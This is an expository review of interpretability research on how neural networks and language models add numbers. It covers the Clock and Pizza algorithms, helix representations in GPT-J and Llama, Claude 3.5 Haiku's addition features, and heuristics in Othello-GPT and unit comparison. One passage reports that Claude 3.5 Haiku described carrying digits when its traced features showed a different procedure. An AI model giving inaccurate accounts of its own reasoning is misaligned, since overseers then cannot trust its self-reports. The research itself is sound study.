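Multiplying coordinates together is hard for a standard MLP layer, which multiplies its input only by fixed weights. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a way to add angles without this multiplication. They called it Pizza, and gave the name Clock to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found.

Both begin with points on a circle. The Pizza algorithm then takes the midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$, which is

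$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each possible answer owns a pair of opposite slices of the disc. The line lies at half the angle of $a+b$. To double the angle, the MLP layer needs only absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The resulting logits are

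$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The second factor is the Clock formula. The first factor weakens the answer when the two numbers lie far apart on the circle, and removes it when they lie opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, even though their sums are different.

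Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza pattern in a network that added modulo 59 and had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight. When they isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explained 75%. With one circle, the network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and with three it answered 91.4% correctly, because the circles fail on different pairs. A network with ordinary attention behaved more like a Clock and answered every pair correctly with three circles.

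The two algorithms don't cover everything that networks learn. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy represented numbers on circles. In networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions, some of which arrange numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, largely unexplained. They also confirmed the doubling of the angle only by listing the MLP layer's outputs for all inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later explained this step as numerical integration, in which a sum over many neurons approximates an integral.

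### Clock and Pizza as one scheme

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both algorithms are versions of a more general one. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number by its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split this way.

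The networks they trained seem to use an approximate version that works for any modulus. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. The groups for different frequencies overlap at the correct answer, so it gets the highest total logit. Clock and Pizza networks may calculate the groups differently but use them in the same way.

This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that $m$ random frequencies contribute equally to the logits for a modulus $n$. With probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ if

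$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

Six frequencies are enough for $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and ten are enough if the modulus is a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, but McCracken and colleagues could not explain why training leads to so few. Their theory also assumes that neurons follow sine waves, which they confirmed for the first layer of their networks. In transformers, they needed more complicated combinations of waves to describe the later layers.

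Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer, the inputs to the neurons formed the same kind of disc in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit Zhong and colleagues described, which has the angle of $a+b$ ready before the MLP layer, does not arise in practice. The two original networks did differ in how strongly their logits depended on $a-b$, but "Clock" now seems a better name for the computation's inputs and outputs than for the steps between them.

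### The helix in three language models

Language models have to do ordinary addition, and training on general text doesn't push them towards any particular method. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2-XL used Fourier features after extra training on addition. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), the model's MLP layers used features with long periods to approximate the size of the answer, while its attention layers used features with short periods to work out remainders.

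In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without any extra training. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. GPT-J and Pythia had done much worse in the experiments of Nikankin and colleagues, probably because those included larger numbers and gave no instruction such as "Output ONLY a number."

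They began with GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer, recorded for every number from 0 to 360. It contained strong patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10. Below 100, where the representation changes abruptly, one direction also grew almost linearly with the number. They combined these observations in one formula for the vector $h_a$ that represents the number $a$:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right].$$

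$B(a)$ has nine entries, one for the line and two for each circle. The matrix $C$ maps these entries into the residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions. The line indicates a number's size, which the circles don't. With a single circle, the numbers would wind around the line like the steps of a spiral staircase, which is why Kantamneni and Tegmark call the structure a helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark included 100 as a period partly because we write numbers in base 10, and the pattern with period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. The main evidence for the helix is therefore their patching experiments.

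In these experiments, the researchers ran the model on a corrupted prompt with a different first number. At that number's token, they replaced the residual stream with the helix formula's vector for the original number. They measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, whether or not the model uses them. The table shows the rise at the best layer of GPT-J, with nine dimensions for both the helix and PCA.

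| Task | Original activation | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a$ divided by 5, without remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the original effect and PCA recovered 74%. The helix also beat PCA on numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect. Removing the helix from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add. PCA did better on three of the five other tasks, so GPT-J probably also represents numbers in ways that the formula doesn't capture.

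### From two helices to an answer in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark next traced the helices through GPT-J's 28 layers. Patching 20 of its 448 attention heads together had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of $a$ and $b$ to the last token. Five others, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, pass the helix of $a+b$ on to the logits. The remaining four do some of both.

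The MLP layers do most of the computation at the last token. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix for $a+b$ fits their outputs increasingly well, and these outputs affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 to layer 27, the MLP layers act more directly on the logits. Their neurons respond mainly to $a+b$, whereas the neurons in layers 14 to 18 respond mainly to $a$ and $b$ separately. The researchers conclude that the earlier layers build the helix for the sum and the later layers read the answer from it.

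They also tested this account on individual neurons. They kept the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effects, about 1% of the total, and replaced the others with their averages. GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts correctly. For each of these neurons, they then fitted the input to its activation function with waves and straight lines:

$$x \cdot k_i \approx \sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\left(c_t\,t + \sum_{T} c_{Tt}\cos\tfrac{2\pi (t - d_{Tt})}{T}\right).$$

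The model kept roughly 75% of its performance when the fitted values replaced the real ones. That is a good result for a formula with 27 constants per neuron, though it leaves a quarter of the performance unexplained. The fits also can't show how the network obtains the sum, because $a+b$ is one of the formula's inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the angle-addition identities, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate that step. A Pizza-like method of averaging and doubling would also turn the helices of $a$ and $b$ into a helix of $a+b$, and it could pass the same tests. They add that a model may combine the Clock algorithm with other methods. The helix of $a+b$ had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two. They think this may be because Llama3.1-8B has a different type of MLP layer.

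### How Llama's neurons form the sum

*Arithmetic in the Wild* comes closer to showing the missing step in Llama3.1-8B. The 28 neurons it links to addition in layer 18 form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activation repeats with its group's period, and the neuron writes to the circle with that same period. When a question requires 18 + 4, a group's contributions add up to an arrow that points to 22 on its circle. Setting all 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

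Without the two neurons with period 2, probability in questions about months moved from the correct answer to its immediate neighbours, as we would expect from the worked sum.

Each of Llama's neurons also multiplies two readings of the residual stream, and the angle-addition identities require products of this kind. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading for each of the two quantities, but in plain addition all 28 mix the two numbers in both readings. The study therefore shows where the sum forms and which neurons form it, but not that they carry out the identities term by term.

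The questions about months also show why a computation shouldn't be inferred from the shape of a representation alone. To find the month six months after August, Llama3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 using its decimal periods and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it arranges the months on a circle of twelve and could find the answer by turning along that circle. When the researchers moved the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes answered 114, which has the same position as 14 on the circle for each decimal period.

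Language models commonly represent numbers on circles. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave-like representations in six models from three families, using ordinary sentences instead of arithmetic prompts. Training doesn't always produce them, however. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained only on addition develop them when an answer is several tokens long, because each token is then the result of a sum modulo 1,000. When the answer is a single token, whether they develop depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

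### Why the answers are often wrong by ten

Angle addition with exact arithmetic would get all 10,000 sums right, as long as the linear part separated 85 from 185. None of the three models gets them all right, so their version of the procedure is not exact. The periodic representation still seems to make the models more accurate than a simpler one would. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding numbers using their positions along the best straight line through GPT-J's representations. The line fitted almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.997), but for sums below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80%.

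When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The equal-weight scores for 37 + 48 fit this pattern, because 75 and 95 score closest to the correct answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency for the 10-too-low errors to occur when the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they mainly would if the model were forgetting to carry. Carrying may matter more for longer numbers, since *Close enough?* describes research that traces off-by-one errors in long additions to noise in a carry signal.

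They suspect that GPT-J's errors arise in the last stage, in which the model turns the helix of $a+b$ into logits. The logits usually rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also score highly. The logits also tend to be lower for larger numbers, which would explain why GPT-J is more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

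## Whether the rival accounts of addition describe the same computation

Both lines of research study GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues report that these models add with a bag of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark report that they use the Clock algorithm to combine helices. If both accounts are right, they must describe the same computation in different terms or cover different parts of it.

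The two teams studied slightly different behaviour. One used operands up to 300 and bare prompts, while the other used operands below 100 and prompts with an instruction. Only about 11% of the pairs in the larger range have both operands below 100, and GPT-J represents larger numbers differently. Some of the disagreement could come from the choice of sums.

### One neuron under two descriptions

A neuron might read the period-10 circle for the result $s$ of an addition, with a key that points to the position of 8. Its input would then be $\cos(36° \times (s-8))$, which is 1 for results that end in 8, 0.81 for results that end in 7 or 9, 0.31 for results that end in 6 or 0, and negative for all other results.

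The matching test of Nikankin and colleagues would label this neuron "result ends in 8" because its strongest activations all come from such results, even though the neuron is a plain wave that also responds to results ending in 7 or 9. (They classify this rule as a digit pattern, and leave modulus 10 out of their modulo heuristics to avoid counting it twice.) The label and the wave both describe the neuron correctly, and differ only in what they imply about its weaker activations.

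For anything that depends only on the last digit, we can translate exactly between the two vocabularies. Write $[s \text{ ends in } d]$ for a rule with the value 1 when $s$ ends in $d$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi s}{10} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} \cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{10}\,[s \text{ ends in } d],$$
$$[s \text{ ends in } 8] = \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \cos\tfrac{2\pi k (s-8)}{10}.$$

The upper equation builds a wave from ten digit rules, and the lower one builds a digit rule from a constant and waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. The helix has no circles with periods of 3⅓ or 2½, so a weighted sum of its coordinates can't reproduce the rule exactly. A neuron's non-linear function can make up for this. If it lets through only inputs above 0.9, the imagined neuron activates only for results that end in 8.

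Range heuristics have a counterpart too. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many influential neurons in GPT-J raise and lower the logits of the possible answers, 0 to 198, with a period of about 200. A wave this long rises and falls only once over all the answers, so it favours one broad band of them. They also found that a neuron that mainly reads a circle with a certain period often changes the logits with the same period. The heuristics account would call this a direct heuristic, which activates on a pattern and promotes matching answers.

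Much of the evidence therefore fits both accounts.

| Finding | Bag of heuristics | Clock algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% of the neurons are enough for most sums | Fits | Fits |
| Linear probes can read the answer from about layer 17 of GPT-J | Fits | Fits, because layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the result |
| GPT-J's wrong numbers are mostly 10 too low or too high | Fits, if digit rules work and range rules fail | Fits |
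| At some layers, a 9-dimensional helix for the result restores GPT-J's answer better than 27 dimensions from PCA | Gives no reason to expect this | Fits |
| The helix works for numbers left out of the fit | Gives no reason to expect this | Fits |
| Replacing GPT-J's neuron inputs with wave formulas loses a quarter of its performance | Fits, if the rest comes from other rules | Leaves this unexplained |

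The 9-dimensional helix is hard to explain if the rules are unrelated, because each rule could then use its own direction in the residual stream. But Nikankin and colleagues don't claim that the rules share no input. Commenting on earlier research on Fourier features in GPT-2, they call these features only part of the explanation, alongside other features and "heuristics relying on these features". A neuron that implements such a heuristic takes a circular representation of a number as input.

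### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a third account of addition, from Anthropic's research on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers with units they call features. Only about 235 of the second network's 30 million features are active on a typical token, which makes them easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers can then trace which features activate which others for a single prompt.

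For "36+59=", researchers found parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, using features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to activate a feature for sums near 92. Another works on the last digits, where a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, a sum near 92 and a final 5 give 95.

The researchers tested this by setting features to the opposite of their normal values. When they did this to the features for the final 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, while the size estimate stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. But the same edit to the final 9 produced 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The experiment supports the separation into paths better than it supports any exact prediction of the new digit.

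The feature for 6 and 9 acts like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. There is a simple reason why a network needs some step of this kind. Suppose that a neuron receives the two operands separately and takes a weighted sum of what it receives. Its input $N(a,b)$ is then one number that depends on $a$ plus another that depends on $b$, so

$$N(36,59) + N(37,58) = N(36,58) + N(37,59).$$

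Both pairs on the left add up to 95. If the neuron activates for both, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too, and the neuron also activates for a sum of 94 or 96. No neuron of this kind can detect the result 95 directly from the operands, so an earlier layer has to combine them first. The argument applies to GPT-J's neurons but not directly to Llama's, which multiply two weighted sums.

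This intermediate step is the least understood part of both earlier accounts. The neurons that implement heuristics for results already receive its output, and the helix experiments did not isolate it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the step looks like a lookup. The whole process could still be a unified algorithm, because column addition on paper also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums.

The rest of the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku is mixed. Many of its features resemble the heuristics in Llama3-8B, and the two paths resemble a coarse and a fine version of the Clock algorithm. But other important features respond to numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and waves don't describe these features well. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

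### The same features outside arithmetic

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also activates in texts that contain no written sum. It activated in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end time of a measurement that began at minute 6. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It also activated in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which is 1995 for volume 36.

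The researchers replaced this feature in the citation with the one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the feature has the same function in a citation as in a sum. It covers only one pair of final digits, but it applies across very different contexts. Descriptions of heuristics as "narrow rules" tend not to distinguish the range of inputs a heuristic covers from the range of contexts it works in. For its pair of digits, this feature is a good example of an invariant mechanism.

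The model can also use the result of a lookup as an intermediate step. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 raise the logit of 9, as they would if the sum appeared alone. But together with features that indicate a longer expression, they also activate features that lead to the correct answer, 27. A rule that only raised the logits of final answers couldn't contribute to this later step.

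When the researchers asked the model how it had found 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced this prompt too and found the same features as before, with no sign of the procedure the model had described. A plausible explanation is that training on human text teaches a model how people explain addition, while the features for adding develop because they improve its predictions, so the two need not match. One example can't show how common such mismatches are, but it is a good reason not to settle the dispute by asking the model.

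### What, how and where

Researchers can describe a computation at three levels: which output it gives for each input, the procedure that produces that output, and the physical or network parts that carry out the procedure. Two calculators may return the same sums by different procedures, and two chips may run the same procedure on different transistors.

Descriptions of the same model at different levels can all be true. "GPT-J adds numbers below 100 and gets about 80% of the sums right" describes what the model computes, "it combines angles" describes the procedure, and "a few thousand neurons in the later layers respond to the result" describes the parts.

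The experiments on heuristics mostly measure parts of the computation. These measurements alone can't establish that the model has no algorithm, because that claim is about the whole procedure. The helix experiments support a procedure, but their evidence has a gap at the step that combines the operands. The accounts contradict each other only if "bag of heuristics" means that the procedure has no description shorter than a list of the heuristics.

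### When a list of rules counts as an algorithm

On a finite set of inputs, a lookup table can match the answers of any algorithm. For the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, a table with 10,000 entries is as accurate as column addition. So correct answers alone can't show whether a network's rules amount to an algorithm. We might instead ask whether a short procedure generates the rules.

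Complexity theory has a precise version of this idea. A circuit of logic gates accepts inputs of only one length, so adding longer numbers requires a larger circuit. In principle, the circuits for different lengths could have nothing in common, and each could have its answers built in. A family of circuits like this could even "solve" problems that no computer program can solve. Theorists exclude this by requiring the family to be uniform, which means that a single program must be able to generate the circuit for every length. The algorithm is then the short program that generates the circuits, even if each circuit looks large and untidy.

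When two numbers are added, a column receives a carry if the digits in some column to its right add up to at least 10 and the digits in each column in between add up to at least 9. In 457 + 546, for example, the units add up to 13 and the tens to 9, so the hundreds receive a carry. A circuit can have a separate detector for every possible pair of starting and receiving columns, and run them all at once. This takes 6 detectors for three-digit numbers and 5,050 for hundred-digit numbers. Each detector uses only part of the input, and they work in no particular order. A researcher who examined them one by one might well call them a bag of heuristics, even though the carry rule defines all of them.

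Transformers have to do much of their work in parallel, since each layer processes its whole input at once. A model whose rules act in parallel and in no fixed order could therefore still be using an algorithm.

The small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 passes this test fairly well, since one short formula describes most of its neurons. The result for GPT-J is much less clear. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted 27 constants to each of 4,587 neurons, or about 124,000 constants in total, which is more than twelve times the number of sums they tested. The helix is a short description of how GPT-J represents numbers, but the description of its neurons is much longer than a table of answers. The neuron description would become short only if another rule predicted the constants.

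Nikankin and colleagues chose the possible ranges for the heuristic labels in advance and spaced them evenly, so a neuron that activates for values from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200". The labels therefore look more regular than the neurons are, and they don't make it easier to find a short rule that generates the heuristics. To look for such a rule, researchers would have to use the neurons' actual boundaries.

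The test is hard to apply to language models for two reasons. First, a trained model is a single network, with no larger versions of itself for longer numbers, so researchers would have to check whether a recipe found from some of its rules predicts the others. Second, the length of a description depends on its vocabulary. In the equations for the last digit, for example, it takes several waves to express one digit rule and ten digit rules to express one wave. A small difference in length between the two accounts may therefore only reflect the terms that researchers chose.

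### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Interventions are meant to decide between explanations, but several explanations can predict all their results. A tiny network is enough to show this. Suppose that its inputs $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, and that it should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It has two neurons,

$$h_1 = x + y, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x + y - 1),$$

and answers "yes" if $h_1 - 2h_2$ is greater than 0.5.

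In the arithmetical explanation, the neuron $h_1$ counts the ones, $h_2$ measures how far the count exceeds one, and the network subtracts twice that excess from the count. In the logical explanation, $h_1$ detects whether at least one input is 1, $h_2$ detects whether both are, and the network outputs "yes" if at least one input is 1 but not both.

If we use activation patching on the two neurons and look only at the network's answers, we can't tell the two explanations apart. For example, take $h_1 = 2$ from the input (1, 1) and insert it into a run on (1, 0), where $h_2 = 0$. Both explanations predict "yes", and the network answers "yes". The explanations agree on all six combinations of values that patching can produce. To separate them, we have to look at the raw score before the cut-off, which is 2 after the patch and 1 in the normal run. The arithmetical explanation predicts this difference,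 but the logical explanation can't account for it.

This problem is called non-identifiability because the data don't identify a single explanation. It also affects larger networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite the Clock and Pizza algorithms as evidence that even one-layer transformers can solve the same task in many ways, and either method could produce GPT-J's helix for the result.

Researchers can also choose different units to describe the same computation. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku belong to the imitating network, which reproduces the MLP layers with a normalised error of about 22%. The researchers acknowledge that these features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important ones may be side effects of the model's periodic representations. Teams that divide the same computation into neurons or into circles can both run successful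 interventions, because both edit something that affects the answer.

A successful intervention rules out only the explanations that predicted a different result. The remaining explanations may not be equally good, because some could fail on new inputs or predict the wrong result for an edit that nobody has tried yet.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

One such test uses operands left out of the analysis, and the helix has already passed a version of it. In another version, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with a period of 100 to all numbers except those ending in 3, then checked where the missing numbers fell. Each was roughly in the expected place, with 93, for example, between 89 and 95. We would expect this from a continuous representation, though the placement isn't precise enough to tell 93 from 92 or 94.

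These numbers also lay between numbers that the fit included. Extrapolation would be harder because GPT-J's main pattern of variation breaks off at 100, so a helix fitted to smaller numbers is probably a poor guide to how the model represents 150.

Nikankin and colleagues did not run an equivalent test of the heuristic labels, since their matching procedure uses a neuron's activations on all prompts. Researchers could instead label neurons using half of the operands and predict their activations on the other half. Labels based on a range or a last digit would probably predict these activations well, which would show that the labels generalise. To decide between the accounts, researchers would have to compare how well a label and a wave predict moderate activations, such as how strongly a neuron labelled "ends in 8" responds to 7 and 9.

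Edits to the shared helix could be more informative. Suppose researchers turn the result's period-10 circle by three steps and leave the rest of the helix unchanged. If all the relevant neurons read this circle, the answer's last digit should tend to move up by three, whatever it was originally. If the model instead has separate rules for separate digits, each with its own inputs, some digits should change and others should not. The circles with periods of 2 and 5 also carry information about the last digit, so a clean test would have to turn them by matching amounts.

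The edits by Du and colleagues to neurons in Llama3-8B come closest to this. Their success rate depended strongly on the pair of digits, and a single rotation that applied equally to all digits wouldn't produce such differences. But the edits didn't target the circle itself, so the result is weak evidence about the helix.

Researchers could also remove the helix and check whether individual neurons for "result ends in 8" still respond to the last digit. Neurons that stop responding depended on the helix. If some still respond, they have another source of information, and the helix account is incomplete.

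### One algorithm in many parts, or many rules

The case for a unified algorithm rests on the same few periods appearing in GPT-J's representations of the operands, in the inputs to its neurons and in its logits. On this view, a neuron for a last digit is one component of the Clock algorithm, just as a carry detector is one component of column addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore describe the other team's heuristics as a competing claim about the same models, but concede that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses.

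Nikankin and colleagues argue that a genuine algorithm would be robust, whereas these models make mistakes. All three models in the helix experiments also do worse when the operands are large. These errors are weaker evidence against an algorithm than they seem, because an algorithm that runs on noisy angles also makes mistakes, and makes them in a recognisable pattern, as GPT-J does when it misses by exactly 10. Their better argument is that the neurons show a variety of patterns, including some that the helix doesn't cover.

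Beckmann and Queloz take a position between these two. They describe a language model as "a motley mix of mechanisms" that run in parallel and differ greatly in quality, ranging from memorised text and shallow shortcuts to general procedures. Training puts little pressure on a large model to keep only one mechanism per task, so it accumulates many, and their combined effect produces the answer. They cite the work on heuristics, on the helix and on Claude 3.5 Haiku together as evidence for this view, and treat calculation with several frequencies as equivalent to calculation with several remainders. They conclude that finding a sound procedure inside a model doesn't guarantee reliable answers, because simpler mechanisms may outweigh it.

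Their example of the network for addition modulo 113 doesn't fit this picture well. They present its five frequencies as a small case of parallel mechanisms, but elsewhere they use the network as their main example of a model that has found a general principle. Since one formula generates all five frequencies, they would be parts of one algorithm under the short-recipe test. Parallel parts are evidence of a mixture only if they differ in kind, as a size estimate and a memorised answer do.

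For GPT-J, the evidence favours a shared helix that many of the heuristic neurons use, though the helix doesn't explain some of the rules. This is less clear for the Llama models. The helix for the result has a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the neurons the other team found in the closely related Llama3-8B look unlike those in GPT-J. They think Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified algorithm, but they did not investigate further. The most detailed evidence for heuristics comes from Llama3-8B, and the most detailed for the Clock comes from GPT-J, so each team may be largely right about the model it studied most closely.

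## Heuristics in board games, comparisons of quantities and other tasks

Most of the dispute over heuristics concerns arithmetic, where the correct procedure is short and numbers have a regular structure that a network can use. Researchers have also studied networks that play a board game, compare lengths, close brackets in code and predict the paths of planets. The correct rule is known for these tasks too, so researchers can compare it with what the network does.

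### How Othello-GPT keeps track of the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal if it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT, an 8-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, learned the game from lists of random legal moves, in which each token names a square, such as A4. Its input doesn't include the board, and the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each disc, because later moves may have changed the disc's colour.

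*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reviews the evidence that the network represents the board anyway. The network's developers trained a non-linear probe for each square to classify it from the activations as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Linear probes did little better than chance. In a follow-up study, their error rate fell below 10% when they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The network also uses this information. When researchers edit the residual stream so that the probes' outputs match a different board, the network produces moves that are legal on the new board.

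Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game. After training on the full set of artificial games, all seven proposed an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. A linear transformation could also map one model's internal representations closely onto another's. This suggests that different networks form similar representations of the board, but it doesn't show how they compute them.

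In July 2024, a team of interpretability researchers published interim results on that question. They found a neuron in the second layer that activates when a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the player who just moved". This is often right. If the opponent had discs on B4 and C4 and the player had one on D4, the move captures B4 and C4, so the player owns all three squares. The neuron's activation doesn't need to depend on whether D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four centre squares that are filled from the start.

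The team also traced how the neuron detects that B4 is occupied. Another neuron, in the first layer, suppresses it when B4 is empty. Three attention heads in the same layer detect whether B4 occurs earlier in the list of moves, and if it does, they inhibit the suppressing neuron.

The rule is a heuristic because it ignores who owns B4 and C4. Suppose B4 already belonged to the player who moved and C4 to the opponent. The move then captures nothing along this row and must have been legal because of some other line. C4 still belongs to the opponent, but the neuron pushes the network's representation of C4 toward the player who moved. In such cases the network takes longer to compute the correct owner, and later layers correct the error. The rule also applies only to these squares, so the neuron doesn't help with the same arrangement of discs elsewhere on the board.

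The team expected a network full of such rules to revise its representation of a square's owner from layer to layer. The probes showed that the represented owner often switched back and forth over the first five layers before it settled. But the team had trained the probes on a later layer, and probes trained separately for each layer might show fewer switches.

### Local rules for legal moves

Othello-GPT must also compute which moves are legal on the board it represents. The team counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that make some move legal, about 17 for each square. They then looked for neurons that activate when any of a small group of these arrangements is present, all of which make the same move legal. They measured each neuron's accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Neurons in three of the later layers detected 75.2% of the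 arrangements with a score above 0.99. When the team lowered the threshold to 0.9 and included all other neurons, the share rose to 90.6%.

Ablating these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5% and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, ablation raised that probability by 15%, so the neurons there lower the probability of legal moves. The team suspects that this comes from training on random games, where the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

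The neurons for legal moves are weak evidence against a unified algorithm. All 1,036 arrangements follow from the one-sentence rule for legal moves, so a short procedure could generate them. The neuron for A4 is stronger evidence, because the correct rule for captures would not generate a detector that ignores who owns the discs. The team's best guess is that the network uses a bag of independent heuristics, but they can't rule out that it also has a succinct algorithm.

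The network may rely on heuristics because of its architecture. Updating the board after every move, as a person would, can take up to 60 steps in a row, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't use the finished board from one move to compute the next. If it completes the board after move 20 in its sixth layer, the computation for move 21 can read that board only in the seventh layer, by which time the board after move 21 should already be complete. The network therefore has to work out captures from partly computed boards, and rules that are usually right may be close to the best it can do. The network is also large for such a simple game, which gave it room to store many separate rules.

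A later bachelor's thesis looked for neurons that each correspond to a single capture rule, such as one that a given number of discs in a given direction must change colour. It found mild evidence that such neurons do not exist. If the network spreads its capture rules over many neurons, the easily described neuron for A4 is not typical.

### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Othello-GPT seems to need hundreds of local rules. By contrast, Sasaki and colleagues argue that two cues explain most of how language models compare quantities with units: which numeral is larger, and which unit is larger. They measure how close a comparison is with the quantity margin. For the numerals $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the unit sizes $s_1$ and $s_2$, it is

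$$QM = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2).$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is −0.04. It is negative because the second length is larger, and close to zero because the two are nearly equal. A margin of 0.2 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6.

The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on comparisons of lengths and masses in metric and imperial units. The models did well when the margin between the two quantities was large, but their accuracy fell sharply when it was near zero. This drop doesn't rule out exact conversion, because a model that converted both lengths to metres but represented the results with some noise would also confuse 110 cm with 1.2 m more often than with 12 m.

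They built surrogate models to separate the two explanations. These are simple linear formulas that predict how strongly a language model prefers one answer over the other. The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences each formula explained ($R^2$) for metric lengths.

| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Margin from −0.2 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
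| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Size of the numeral difference and of the unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which numeral and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All heuristic cues together | 0.886 | 0.687 |

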